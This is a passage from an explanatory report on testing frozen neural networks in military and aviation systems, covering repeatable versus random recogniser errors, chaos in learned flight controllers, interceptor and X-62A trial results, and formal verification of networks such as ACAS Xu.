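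Retraining can also make other results worse. Shaya trained networks with images at the test angle for all but a few types of vehicle. With a 45-degree gap between the training and test angles, accuracy on the types without those images was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. The network mostly misclassified these vehicles as types that did have images at that angle. A developer who adds pictures of tanks to fix a failure on tanks should therefore also retest the network on other vehicles, such as lorries.

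All these tests can reveal errors, but an error rate alone does not show whether the same errors would happen again. Suppose a recogniser misreads 50 of 500 snowy scenes, and testers rerun the same recordings. If the recogniser is deterministic, it will misread the same 50. If each scene instead had an independent 10% chance of being misread on each run, the recogniser would misread about 50 scenes on the second run, but only about 5 of them would be scenes it had also misread on the first. The table shows how to tell repeatable errors from random ones in each kind of test.

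| Test | If the recogniser is deterministic | If chance in the software causes the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding snow to 500 scenes | The same scenes fail on every run | The number of failures stays similar, but the scenes change |
| Shifting an image by one pixel | Each version keeps its own label on every run | The unshifted image also changes label between runs |
| Searching for a failure | The image found fails every time | The image found often succeeds on a later run |
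| Using withheld terrain | A second run gives the same list of failures | A second run gives a different list |

A system can also have both problems, and replaying every recording at least once shows how much each contributes.

### Foreseeable in kind and in the instance

One might object that errors like these are foreseeable, because engineers have known for years that recognisers do badly with unfamiliar angles, backgrounds and weather. Simpson introduced the Air Force result with the words "What a surprise", apparently as a joke. On this view, someone who sends a recogniser trained in summer into a snowy battle can't later call its mistakes unpredictable.

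The objection is right that testers can foresee the kind of error a recogniser will make. A tester who has seen accuracy fall from 60% to 30% in snow can predict that a force using the recogniser in winter will get many more wrong labels, and roughly how many. But the tester does not know whether the drone will misread the particular vehicle it meets on a given morning.

The recogniser's confidence is not much help with that, since the Air Force program was about 90% confident but right only about a quarter of the time. Jung and colleagues found almost no warning sign in the original pictures. A slight change had a 48% to 60% chance of flipping a model's first answer, whether the model had been sure or unsure of it. Other models were a better guide. A much smaller open model flipped on 31 of the 41 pictures on which GPT-5.5 flipped. The smaller model flipped on about 48% of pictures overall,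 so one would expect about 20 if the two models' flips were unrelated.

Testing can help describe known kinds of failure more narrowly. "Fails in snow" might become "fails on tracked vehicles in snow when the sun is low and the camera is behind them", which is closer to a prediction about a single scene. Broad descriptions can be wrong for particular objects. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the model DINOv3 generally did best across changes of viewpoint, but at extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. Its overall ranking would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model for those objects at those angles.

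Sometimes engineers can also foresee the result for a particular target. If the target is a bridge or a parked radar, they can take reconnaissance pictures, render the views that the drone will probably have on its approach, and run the recogniser on them. The real images will differ slightly. With DINOv2, a random shift of one pixel left the label unchanged 97.6% of the time, and a shift of nine pixels 95.9%, so the test would be a good guide but not a guarantee. Changes in light or weather would make it less reliable. Engineers can't run this test for a vehicle that nobody has spotted yet.

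How much this matters depends on the decision. A commander deciding whether to use the drone in winter needs to know only that it tends to fail in snow, because she can ground it when it snows. But if she wants to know whether it will mistake a particular bus for a troop carrier, she can learn only the odds from its failure rate in snow.

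## Testing a fixed controller in a feedback loop

A controller's output helps determine its next input. If the controller turns the rudder, the aircraft yaws, the target moves across the camera image, and the controller receives different numbers a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers call this a feedback loop, or a closed loop.

A replay test leaves the loop open, because the recorded inputs stay the same whatever the controller does. It can show that a controller is deterministic, but a controller that passes could still crash the aircraft. To find out how a flight will go, engineers have to let the commands act on a real or simulated aircraft.

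### How small differences grow

If two flights differ by one millionth in one input and the difference doubles at every step, it reaches 2²⁰ millionths, or about 1.05, after 20 steps. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 20 steps in 0.4 seconds. Measuring the input a thousand times more precisely delays the same result by only ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

This growth needs no chance. The following network has one input and two "max" steps, and its output becomes its next input:

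next x = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

The network outputs 2x when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is larger, so an x that starts between 0 and 1 stays in that range. Mathematicians call this formula the tent map, after the shape of its graph. The table shows two runs whose starting values of x differ by one millionth.

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.123456 | 0.123457 | 0.000001 |
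| 5 | 0.049408 | 0.049376 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.418944 | 0.419968 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.593792 | 0.561024 | 0.032768 |
| 18 | 0.750336 | 0.488192 | 0.262144 |
| 20 | 0.998656 | 0.047232 | 0.951424 |

If the software turned an aircraft left whenever x was above 0.5 and right otherwise, the two runs would give the same commands for 17 steps and opposite commands at the 18th step.

Mathematicians call such behaviour deterministic chaos. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) criticises work on reinforcement learning for often treating chaos as if it were random noise. An observer can easily confuse the two, but a chaotic run repeats if someone restores its exact starting state. Its first steps are also quite predictable. Someone who knew the starting value to within a millionth could forecast the first ten steps to within about a thousandth.

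### Controllers that shrink differences

Most controllers are supposed to do the opposite. Suppose a drone's nose drifts off course, and without correction the deviation grows by half at each step. The controller subtracts k times the deviation, so:

next deviation = (1.5 − k) × deviation

With k = 1.2, a deviation of 1 degree shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027. Two flights that start a degree apart soon have practically the same heading. If k is below 0.5, the correction is too weak and the deviation keeps growing. If k is above 2.5, the controller overcorrects so much that each swing is bigger than the last.

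A delay can also turn a good controller into a bad one. If the controller with k = 1.2 receives every measurement one step late, the swings grow by nearly 10% a step, even though the drone and the weights are the same. Timing also mattered when van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) built a small drone that a neural network steers towards other drones. They trained the network on flight data arriving 40 to 50 times a second, but in early test flights it received data only 10 to 20 times a second. Their paper, *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, lists matching the two rates among its key lessons.

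Flights differ even under a stabilising controller, because the wind keeps adding new deviations. If each gust in the example with k = 1.2 adds at most 1 degree, the total deviation cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 degrees. Engineers can then foresee the limit of the drone's deviation, but not its exact path. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines a stable controller as one that, without disturbances, keeps the system near a target state or brings it back there. With random disturbances, the controller has to do so only on average or with high probability.

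*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports this pattern in learned drone controllers. An error measure that gives more weight to late errors was 35% to 60% higher in real flight than in simulation, but every controller still settled on its target.

In some aircraft, software other than the neural network keeps the aircraft stable. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that an F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. Its flight control system makes it flyable and treats the pilot's stick movements as requests. The AI agents that fought mock dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. The Gripen E also keeps software such as the Centaur agent separate from its flight control system, according to *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* (Felstead,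 2025). This arrangement makes a bad command less likely to cause a loss of control, but the network's commands still determine where the aircraft goes.

### Chaos measured in trained controllers

Since a learned controller may shrink differences or amplify them, testers have to measure which it does. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a very small difference:

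λ = (1/t) × ln(difference after t steps / difference at the start)

The exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, for the tent map and ln 0.3, or about −1.2, for the drone with k = 1.2. Small differences grow when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured how fast a small change in the starting state grows under controllers trained with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They moved the starting state by 0.0001 in simulations with no randomness and tracked the difference over 1,000 steps. The growth exponent was zero with a controller that did nothing, so the instability came from the trained controllers acting on the simulated bodies.

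On the simplest tasks, two of the algorithms produced stable controllers, while the third, Dreamer V3, produced slightly chaotic ones. On the tasks with a walking or running figure, all three produced chaotic controllers. Dreamer V3's walking controller had an exponent of about 0.16, which means that a small difference between two runs doubles about every 4.3 steps and takes about 57 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1. With a controller from a different algorithm, changing the angle of the figure's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs clearly diverge after 50 steps.

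Young and Pugeault conclude that nobody can predict the long-term behaviour of such a system from an approximate measurement. This is true of the figure's exact posture, but a tester may not need to predict the exact posture. The Dreamer V3 controller for standing was also chaotic, yet it averaged 973 out of 1,000, so a tester could safely predict that it would usually stay up. The walking task is more worrying, because a tiny change at the start could sharply reduce the total score of a controller that did well on average.

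They also trained controllers with a penalty for letting predicted paths spread apart. For standing, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065, and the controller scored about 11 points lower. But for swinging a pole upright, the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024, so engineers still have to measure the result. *React to Surprises* (2025) instead restricts the network's design, with the aim that every possible set of weights gives a stable loop over a wide range of conditions.

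None of Young and Pugeault's tasks involved flying, so their numbers should not be applied to aircraft. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that only some simulated systems were sensitive to their starting state. According to the paper, the exponent depends on factors including the system's physics, its damping, the controller and the degree of actuation (roughly, how many of the system's movements the controller can drive). The same weights could therefore be stable on one airframe and unstable on another.

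Controllers with a memory need longer tests. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), the experimenters kept the weights fixed and disturbed only the network's memory, once in the middle of a run. In two video games, the memory could take a long time to approach a stable pattern again. A tester who stopped too early might have classed those controllers as unstable, or missed how they behaved during the recovery.

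### From simulation to real flight

Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor shows how chance can affect a flight even when the controller follows a fixed rule. A detection program draws a box around the target in the camera image. A filter estimates the target's position and speed from successive boxes, and the network turns 114 numbers into commands for the throttle and control surfaces. The researchers trained the network in a simulator with random wind and sensor noise, and varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%. After the network intercepted a stationary virtual target in real flight, they stopped developing it so that later tests would use the same network.

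Suppose a gust pushes the interceptor's nose 1 degree to the left on one flight but not on another. With this camera, the target then appears about 19 pixels further to the right. The filter's estimate changes, the network gives a different rudder command, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different direction. A six-second interception involves about 300 such commands. The two paths can differ even if nothing but the gust is random.

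The first test flights were difficult, partly because it was hard to keep a real moving drone in the camera's view while the network took control. The researchers therefore switched to virtual targets, which the software added to the camera image as boxes, and later went back to a real drone.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 |
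| Real drone | 6 | 3 |

Against the real drone, the pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision, so an "interception" means that the aircraft came close enough for the pilots to count it as one. Three of the six attempts succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88% for the true success rate. Simulation allowed far more runs. There, the network succeeded 83% of the time when chasing from behind, as it had in most of its training, but only 47% of the time when approaching at 45 degrees.

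Two of the attempts against the moving virtual target ended with the interceptor steering away from it. The researchers think the filter had produced a range far outside the training data. In a feedback loop, a bad command can make the next input even less like the training data, for instance by turning the camera away from the target. A controller's own outputs can therefore lead to novel inputs, which can't happen when a recogniser is tested on a fixed set of images.

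One input to an earlier version of the controller was the time since the start of the engagement, which never grew very large in training. During test flights, the controller kept running while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this time rose far above its training range and the controller behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had not been useful.

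The network's oddest behaviour was to swing the rudder back and forth continuously, both in simulation and in flight. The researchers considered whether the swinging helped to measure range, find a lost target or slow the aircraft, and found evidence against each idea. They never explained it, but they found that the swings grew almost in proportion to the range that the network received as input, and that feeding it a false range changed them accordingly. This relationship makes it possible to predict roughly how much the rudder will swing without knowing why it swings.

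### Finding out why two flights differed

A simulator can repeat the same gusts, which engineers can't do in real flight. When Van Hamersveld and colleagues compared the network with two conventional controllers, they started the simulator's random-number generator from the same number each time, so all three faced the same random disturbances. Engineers can use the same method to find out why one controller flew two different paths.

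| Change between two simulated runs | What a difference in the path measures |
|---|---|
| None | Randomness in the controller's software or the simulator |
| A tiny shift in the starting position | Whether the loop amplifies differences or shrinks them |
| The wind | The effect of the wind |
| The sensor noise | The effect of the noise |

The run with no changes should come first, because it would show whether the controller still chooses its commands at random. Wind and noise together may have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, since each can change how the controller responds to the other.

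Reusing the same random numbers can still produce different disturbances. In this simulator, the detection program is more likely to lose sight of a distant target. If a gust pushes the interceptor further from its target, a random number that would have resulted in "detected" may now result in "lost". An engineer who wants exactly the same sensor errors has to record the errors and replay them.

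Repeating a real flight in a simulator also requires good records. On one attempt against the stationary virtual target, the interceptor turned away about 70 metres short. The researchers suspected a bad estimate from the filter but could not check, because they had not logged its estimates on that flight. When they flew against the real drone, they logged the filter once a second, although the network was giving commands about 50 times a second.

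The simulator can also be wrong. After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered an error in their training simulator that made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The network still worked in the air, but an investigator who had used the faulty simulator to explain a strange turn might have blamed the wind for something the error caused.

Replaying a controller's recorded commands is a different test from running the controller itself, and it may not reproduce the flight. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), a learned controller reduced the drag on a blunt object in a turbulent flow. When the experimenters replayed the same sequence of commands from a different starting state, the commands worked markedly less well. They had worked the first time because the controller chose each one in response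 to the flow at that moment.

### Trials in fighter aircraft

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI, a company that developed agents for the programme, describes one problem in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that linked closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training.

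By September 2023, the aircraft had made 21 test flights and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials would not tell Defense News how often the AI had won (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024).

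The agents were probably frozen while they flew, though their developers replaced them often. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says a team flies an agent, updates it with the flight data and flies the new version within hours. Defense News reports that teams sometimes uploaded software while the jet was in the air. Kohler counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a series of controllers, and a good result for one is weaker evidence about the next version than about the one that flew.

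Kohler also calls the AI "non-deterministic" without explaining the term. It could mean that the agents drew some commands at random, or only that people found the agents hard to predict. A replay test would show whether any commands were drawn at random.

In flights from 2006 to 2008, NASA tested an aircraft controller whose neural network kept learning in the air. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the concerns that emerged. In 2009, NASA began its next project, which aimed to develop adaptive controllers that engineers could check more thoroughly.

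In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A against simulated missiles, using agents trained to evade them. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and put them through increasingly realistic simulations, and that at least five reached the live flights. The crew chose an agent on a tablet and pressed "go". They expected most of the manoeuvres, but once an agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

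The manoeuvre surprised the crew because human pilots rarely turn that way, but their surprise is not evidence that the software acted randomly. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that engineers could recreate behaviour from the flights in simulation and then test an update within hours. If they could also recreate this turn, a long enough search in simulation might have found it before the flight.

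Early X-62A agents had an easier task than a pilot in combat because they received the opponent's position and movements directly as data, as Search points out. A newer trial used a real sensor, an infrared pod, to track the target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights and does not mention any failed attempts. Even if there were none, 27 successes would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%, and only in similar conditions.

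Other F-16s have since joined the tests. DARPA (2026) reported in July that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, which lets the pilot hand control to the agent with a switch. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

In Sweden, the Gripen team deliberately changed the starting distances and speeds on the third flight and cut off the command data that Centaur had been receiving, according to Breaking Defense. This is a sensible way to test how sensitive the controller is to such changes, but a single flight cannot cover many combinations.

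### Two learned controllers in combat

Trials so far have mostly set a learned controller against a human pilot or a simulated opponent. If both sides use learned controllers, each one's manoeuvres become the other's inputs. Neither developer has the other's weights, so neither can run the two networks together in advance, even if both are frozen and deterministic.

Two controllers that are stable separately can also be unstable together. Suppose each aircraft always turns 20% faster than its opponent did at the previous step. Against an opponent turning at a steady 5 degrees a second, either one settles at 6. But if they fight each other, their turn rates grow by 20% a step until the aircraft reach their limits. If two such fights started with turn rates 0.01 degrees a second apart, the difference would pass 1 degree a second after 26 steps. Neither developer would have found this by testing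 against aircraft in steady turns.

Rueß and Burton raise a similar worry about self-driving cars from different makers, which may follow different norms of behaviour in the same traffic. They point out that no single manufacturer controls the system the cars form together. Carmakers could agree on common rules or share data, which enemies are unlikely to do.

Developers can prepare a controller by training it against other learned controllers. Helsing (2025) trained Centaur by self-play, in which an agent practises against versions of itself. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a pursuer and an evader against each other in simulation, then flew a real quadcopter as the pursuer, with no further training, against a simulated evader. Both methods produce opponents that react, but these opponents come from the same developer and simulator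 as the controller. An enemy's controller may use manoeuvres that the training opponents never learned.

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that preceded the X-62A flights, addressed part of this problem by having teams' agents fight one another as well as human pilots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry, which switched between several networks that specialised in different parts of a fight. In such a design, a small change in the opponent's position could trigger a switch to a different network and change the course of the fight.

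A tester can keep some opponents secret from the developer, just as testers of recognisers keep back some terrain. The tester can then run thousands of simulated fights from slightly different starting positions to get a win rate and a list of the ways the controller loses. If the fights are chaotic, the tester cannot predict the next one, but the win rate may still be steady enough to plan with. However, the win rate applies only to the opponents in the test, and the enemy can change its controller overnight.

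## Proving what a fixed network will do over a range of inputs

Tests show only what a network did on the inputs tested. But a frozen network is a fixed calculation, so engineers can sometimes prove how it will respond to every input in a range without trying each one, much as a mathematician can prove something about all even numbers. Computer scientists call this formal verification.

### Interval bounds

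The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that contains every value that number could take. In the small two-sensor network, the score is 2·h1 − 3·h2 − 0.5, where h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose the sensors read 0.6 and 0.2, but each reading may be off by up to 0.05. Then x1 lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x2 between 0.15 and 0.25.

The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.3 and at most 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.3 and −0.1, so h2 is always 0. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1 and at most 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since a positive score means "target", the network returns "target" for every pair of readings in the range. This proof covers infinitely many pairs with about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

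Before doing this calculation, an engineer might not have known how the network would label readings of 0.5731 and 0.2218. Now she knows, although nobody has run the network on them or collected new data. Analysis alone removed the uncertainty, so it was epistemic. People can also prove things about chance processes, for example that an ordinary die never shows a seven, but nobody can prove what a fair die will show on the next throw. With the frozen network, the engineer can narrow the range to a single input, and the interval then shrinks to a single score.

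The method gives looser bounds on wider ranges. If x1 runs from 0.6 to 1.0 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.6, h1 lies between 0 and 0.8 and h2 between 0 and 0.6. Combining these ranges gives a lower bound of 2 × 0 − 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 = −2.3 and an upper bound of 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.1. The true range is −1.5 to 0.7.

The bounds are loose because the method treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary separately, though both depend on the same two readings. A score of −2.3 would need h1 to be 0, which happens only when both readings are 0.6, and h2 to be 0.6, which happens only when x1 is 1.0. Similarly, h1 reaches 0.8 only at readings of 1.0 and 0.2, where h2 is 0.2 and the score is 0.5. Loose bounds can't produce a false proof, but they can be too wide to prove a true claim, such as that the score never exceeds 0.9 in this range.

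Engineers can tighten the bounds by cutting the range into smaller squares and applying the method to each.

| Number of squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −1.9 | 1.1 |
| 16 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| 64 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| True range | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Sixteen squares are enough to prove that the score never exceeds 0.9. But the number of pieces this way of splitting produces grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each side into eight gives 64 squares for two inputs and more than a billion boxes for ten.

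It is often better to split the range where one of the "max" steps switches on or off. In this range x1 is never less than x2, so h1 needs no split. The other step switches on where x1 + x2 passes 1. Below that line the score is 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 0.5, and above it the score is −x1 − 5·x2 + 2.5. Both are plain weighted sums, which always take their highest and lowest values at the corners of a straight-sided region. The score is 0.3, 0.7 and −0.1 at the corners of the region below the line, and 0.7, 0.5, −1.5, −1.1 and −0.1 at the corners of the region above it. This one split therefore gives the true range of the score, −1.5 to 0.7.

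### Exact verification of the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known exact proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had mainly used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit in the memory of certified aircraft computers. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 "max" steps, or switches.

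Developers of collision-avoidance systems had earlier relied on tests that included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such tests can't rule out faults between the points tested. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input in the stated range that violates the property being checked. It turns the network's weighted sums into equations and starts from trial values that satisfy them but may fall outside the allowed ranges or break the "max" rule at some switches. It then repairs these violations one at a time. If five repairs don't settle a switch, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the switch on and one with it off. Values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

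300 switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on-off combinations. Bounds like those above rule out most of them, because a switch whose input is always positive or always negative doesn't need to be split into separate on and off cases. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the switches before the bounds determined the rest.

They checked ten properties, and the table gives six of them.

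| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first case) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second case) | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
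| Aircraft close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, the runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that the developers had already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the developers decided that this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather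 than the networks.

Wider ranges took much longer to check. Around one chosen input, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that the advice stayed the same if each of its values changed by up to 0.01 on the network's scale. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours. Around another input, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 did not alter the advice, but found a change of no more than 0.05 that did.

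These proofs cover only the advice the network gives. Whether two aircraft will stay apart if one follows that advice also depends on how they fly, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any of a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

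Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds, where every condition has the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can check one condition like this:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

If all three statements are false, y is 1 − 1 = 0. If one is true, y is 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three are true, y is still 1, because the "max" replaces the negative number with zero. For a condition that contains "not a", the network uses 1 − a in place of a. The last step adds up the results, so if the puzzle has 50 conditions, the total can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. Some extra switches prevent inputs like 0.5 from producing a false solution.

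A program that could quickly verify any such network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle. This result describes the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify. But each switch that the bounds leave undecided can double the work, so ten more can multiply it by 1,024.

A fixed network either has a given property over a range of inputs or it doesn't, whether or not anyone has found out, so the difficulty of proving it doesn't come from chance. When a verification program runs out of time, a faster program or a longer run may still find the answer. For some networks, though, this could take so long that the uncertainty is reducible only in principle.

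### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with refined bounds calculated on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, settled 3,108.

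The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, but each tool now gets only 116 seconds per property. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and other adjustable numbers. The largest network in the 2026 contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million of these and takes 150,528 input values. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all of them to change.

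A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The contest's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only about 70,000 adjustable numbers, because the organisers of that problem set kept them small to make verification feasible. The winner's 94% also does not predict how often a proof would succeed on some other network. The α,β-CROWN team had removed easy problems from three of the sets it proposed, and another set's proposer had chosen problems by how long α,β-CROWN took to solve them.

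Training a network to be easier to verify may make it less accurate. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right 83.5% of the time. For 66.0% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that it would give the right label even if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of full brightness. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was right only 57.2% of the time, and the proof for that wider range succeeded on 35.5% of photographs. Across six networks trained for verification, 5% of 60,000 problems were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

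These methods often suit controllers better than recognisers, because many controllers have only a few inputs. In one set of problems in the 2026 contest, the tools have to prove that a controller for a simulated quadcopter is stable. They do this using a function that assigns a number to each state of the aircraft, and that number should fall as the aircraft settles. For the earlier drone whose heading error shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each step, the size of the error would serve as this function. Such a proof covers the whole feedback loop for every starting state in the range, which no number of simulated flights can do.

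But the loop contains a model of the aircraft, in this case another small network trained to approximate its motion. If the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real aircraft. A proof based on the faulty simulator that van Hamersveld and colleagues used to train their interceptor would have had the same fault.

### What a proof leaves out

Someone has to write a property as a formula before anyone can prove it. This was possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so "directly ahead" is a range of angles. Nobody has a formula that defines "is a tank" in terms of pixels, and engineers who had one would have little need for a neural network to recognise tanks. Rueß and Burton call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap". They attribute it partly to surroundings that are too complex and unpredictable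 to describe in full.

Image problems in the competition therefore mostly use consistency as a substitute, meaning that the label should stay the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. If a recogniser labels a picture of a tractor "tank", a successful proof shows that it will also label every nearly identical picture "tank".

Another substitute uses a second network to draw pictures. In one set of problems, this generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The network joined to it, called a discriminator, estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool has to prove that the estimate is nearly right for a whole range of distances and surroundings. This property is much closer to what a user cares about, but it covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If the generator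 had never learned to draw netting, the proof would not cover vehicles under nets.

A proof also covers only the stated range. The proof for readings near 0.6 and 0.2 does not cover readings of 3 and −1, where the small network's score is 4.5. For images, the range can be too narrow to include even a second photograph of the same scene. The vision transformer problems allow a pixel to change by at most 1/255, and the 1% sensor noise in the earlier example is more than twice that for a pixel close to full brightness.

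Ranges that describe camera movement are closer to real conditions, but those in the competition are still tiny. In one set of problems, an indoor camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A drone would leave such a range almost immediately, so these proofs can't replace testing the network from new viewpoints.

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in the weapon rounds its results. This rarely matters if the proof leaves a margin. The lowest score in the first worked example was 0.1, so a rounding error in the seventh digit could not change the label, though it could if the score were close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues report that, to deal with this, the 2026 organisers ran every claimed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the input was valid but the output missed the required value by up to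 0.0001, the organisers gave the tool full points but did not treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases may come out differently on other software.

Engineers also need to verify the version of the network that will fly, since a proof about the original may not hold after conversion to 8-bit numbers.

The verification program may also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that this made its answers certain. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers test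 for false claims with problems whose answers they already know, including networks built from logic puzzles, and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Frozen models in civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators also have to decide what evidence to accept for a frozen network, and they rely mainly on a defined operating range and a controlled development process. Under their usual software rules, engineers trace each line of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise all of the code. These rules don't fit neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test exercises every part of a network to some degree, so a tester could report 100% coverage after one image.

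The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, EASA's guidance concentrates on the fixed model that will run on board. Developers must show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour, and they must reassess it if the onboard hardware changes. They must also estimate how well its measured performance will carry over to new inputs. Formal verification is one of the methods under study for meeting EASA's requirements.

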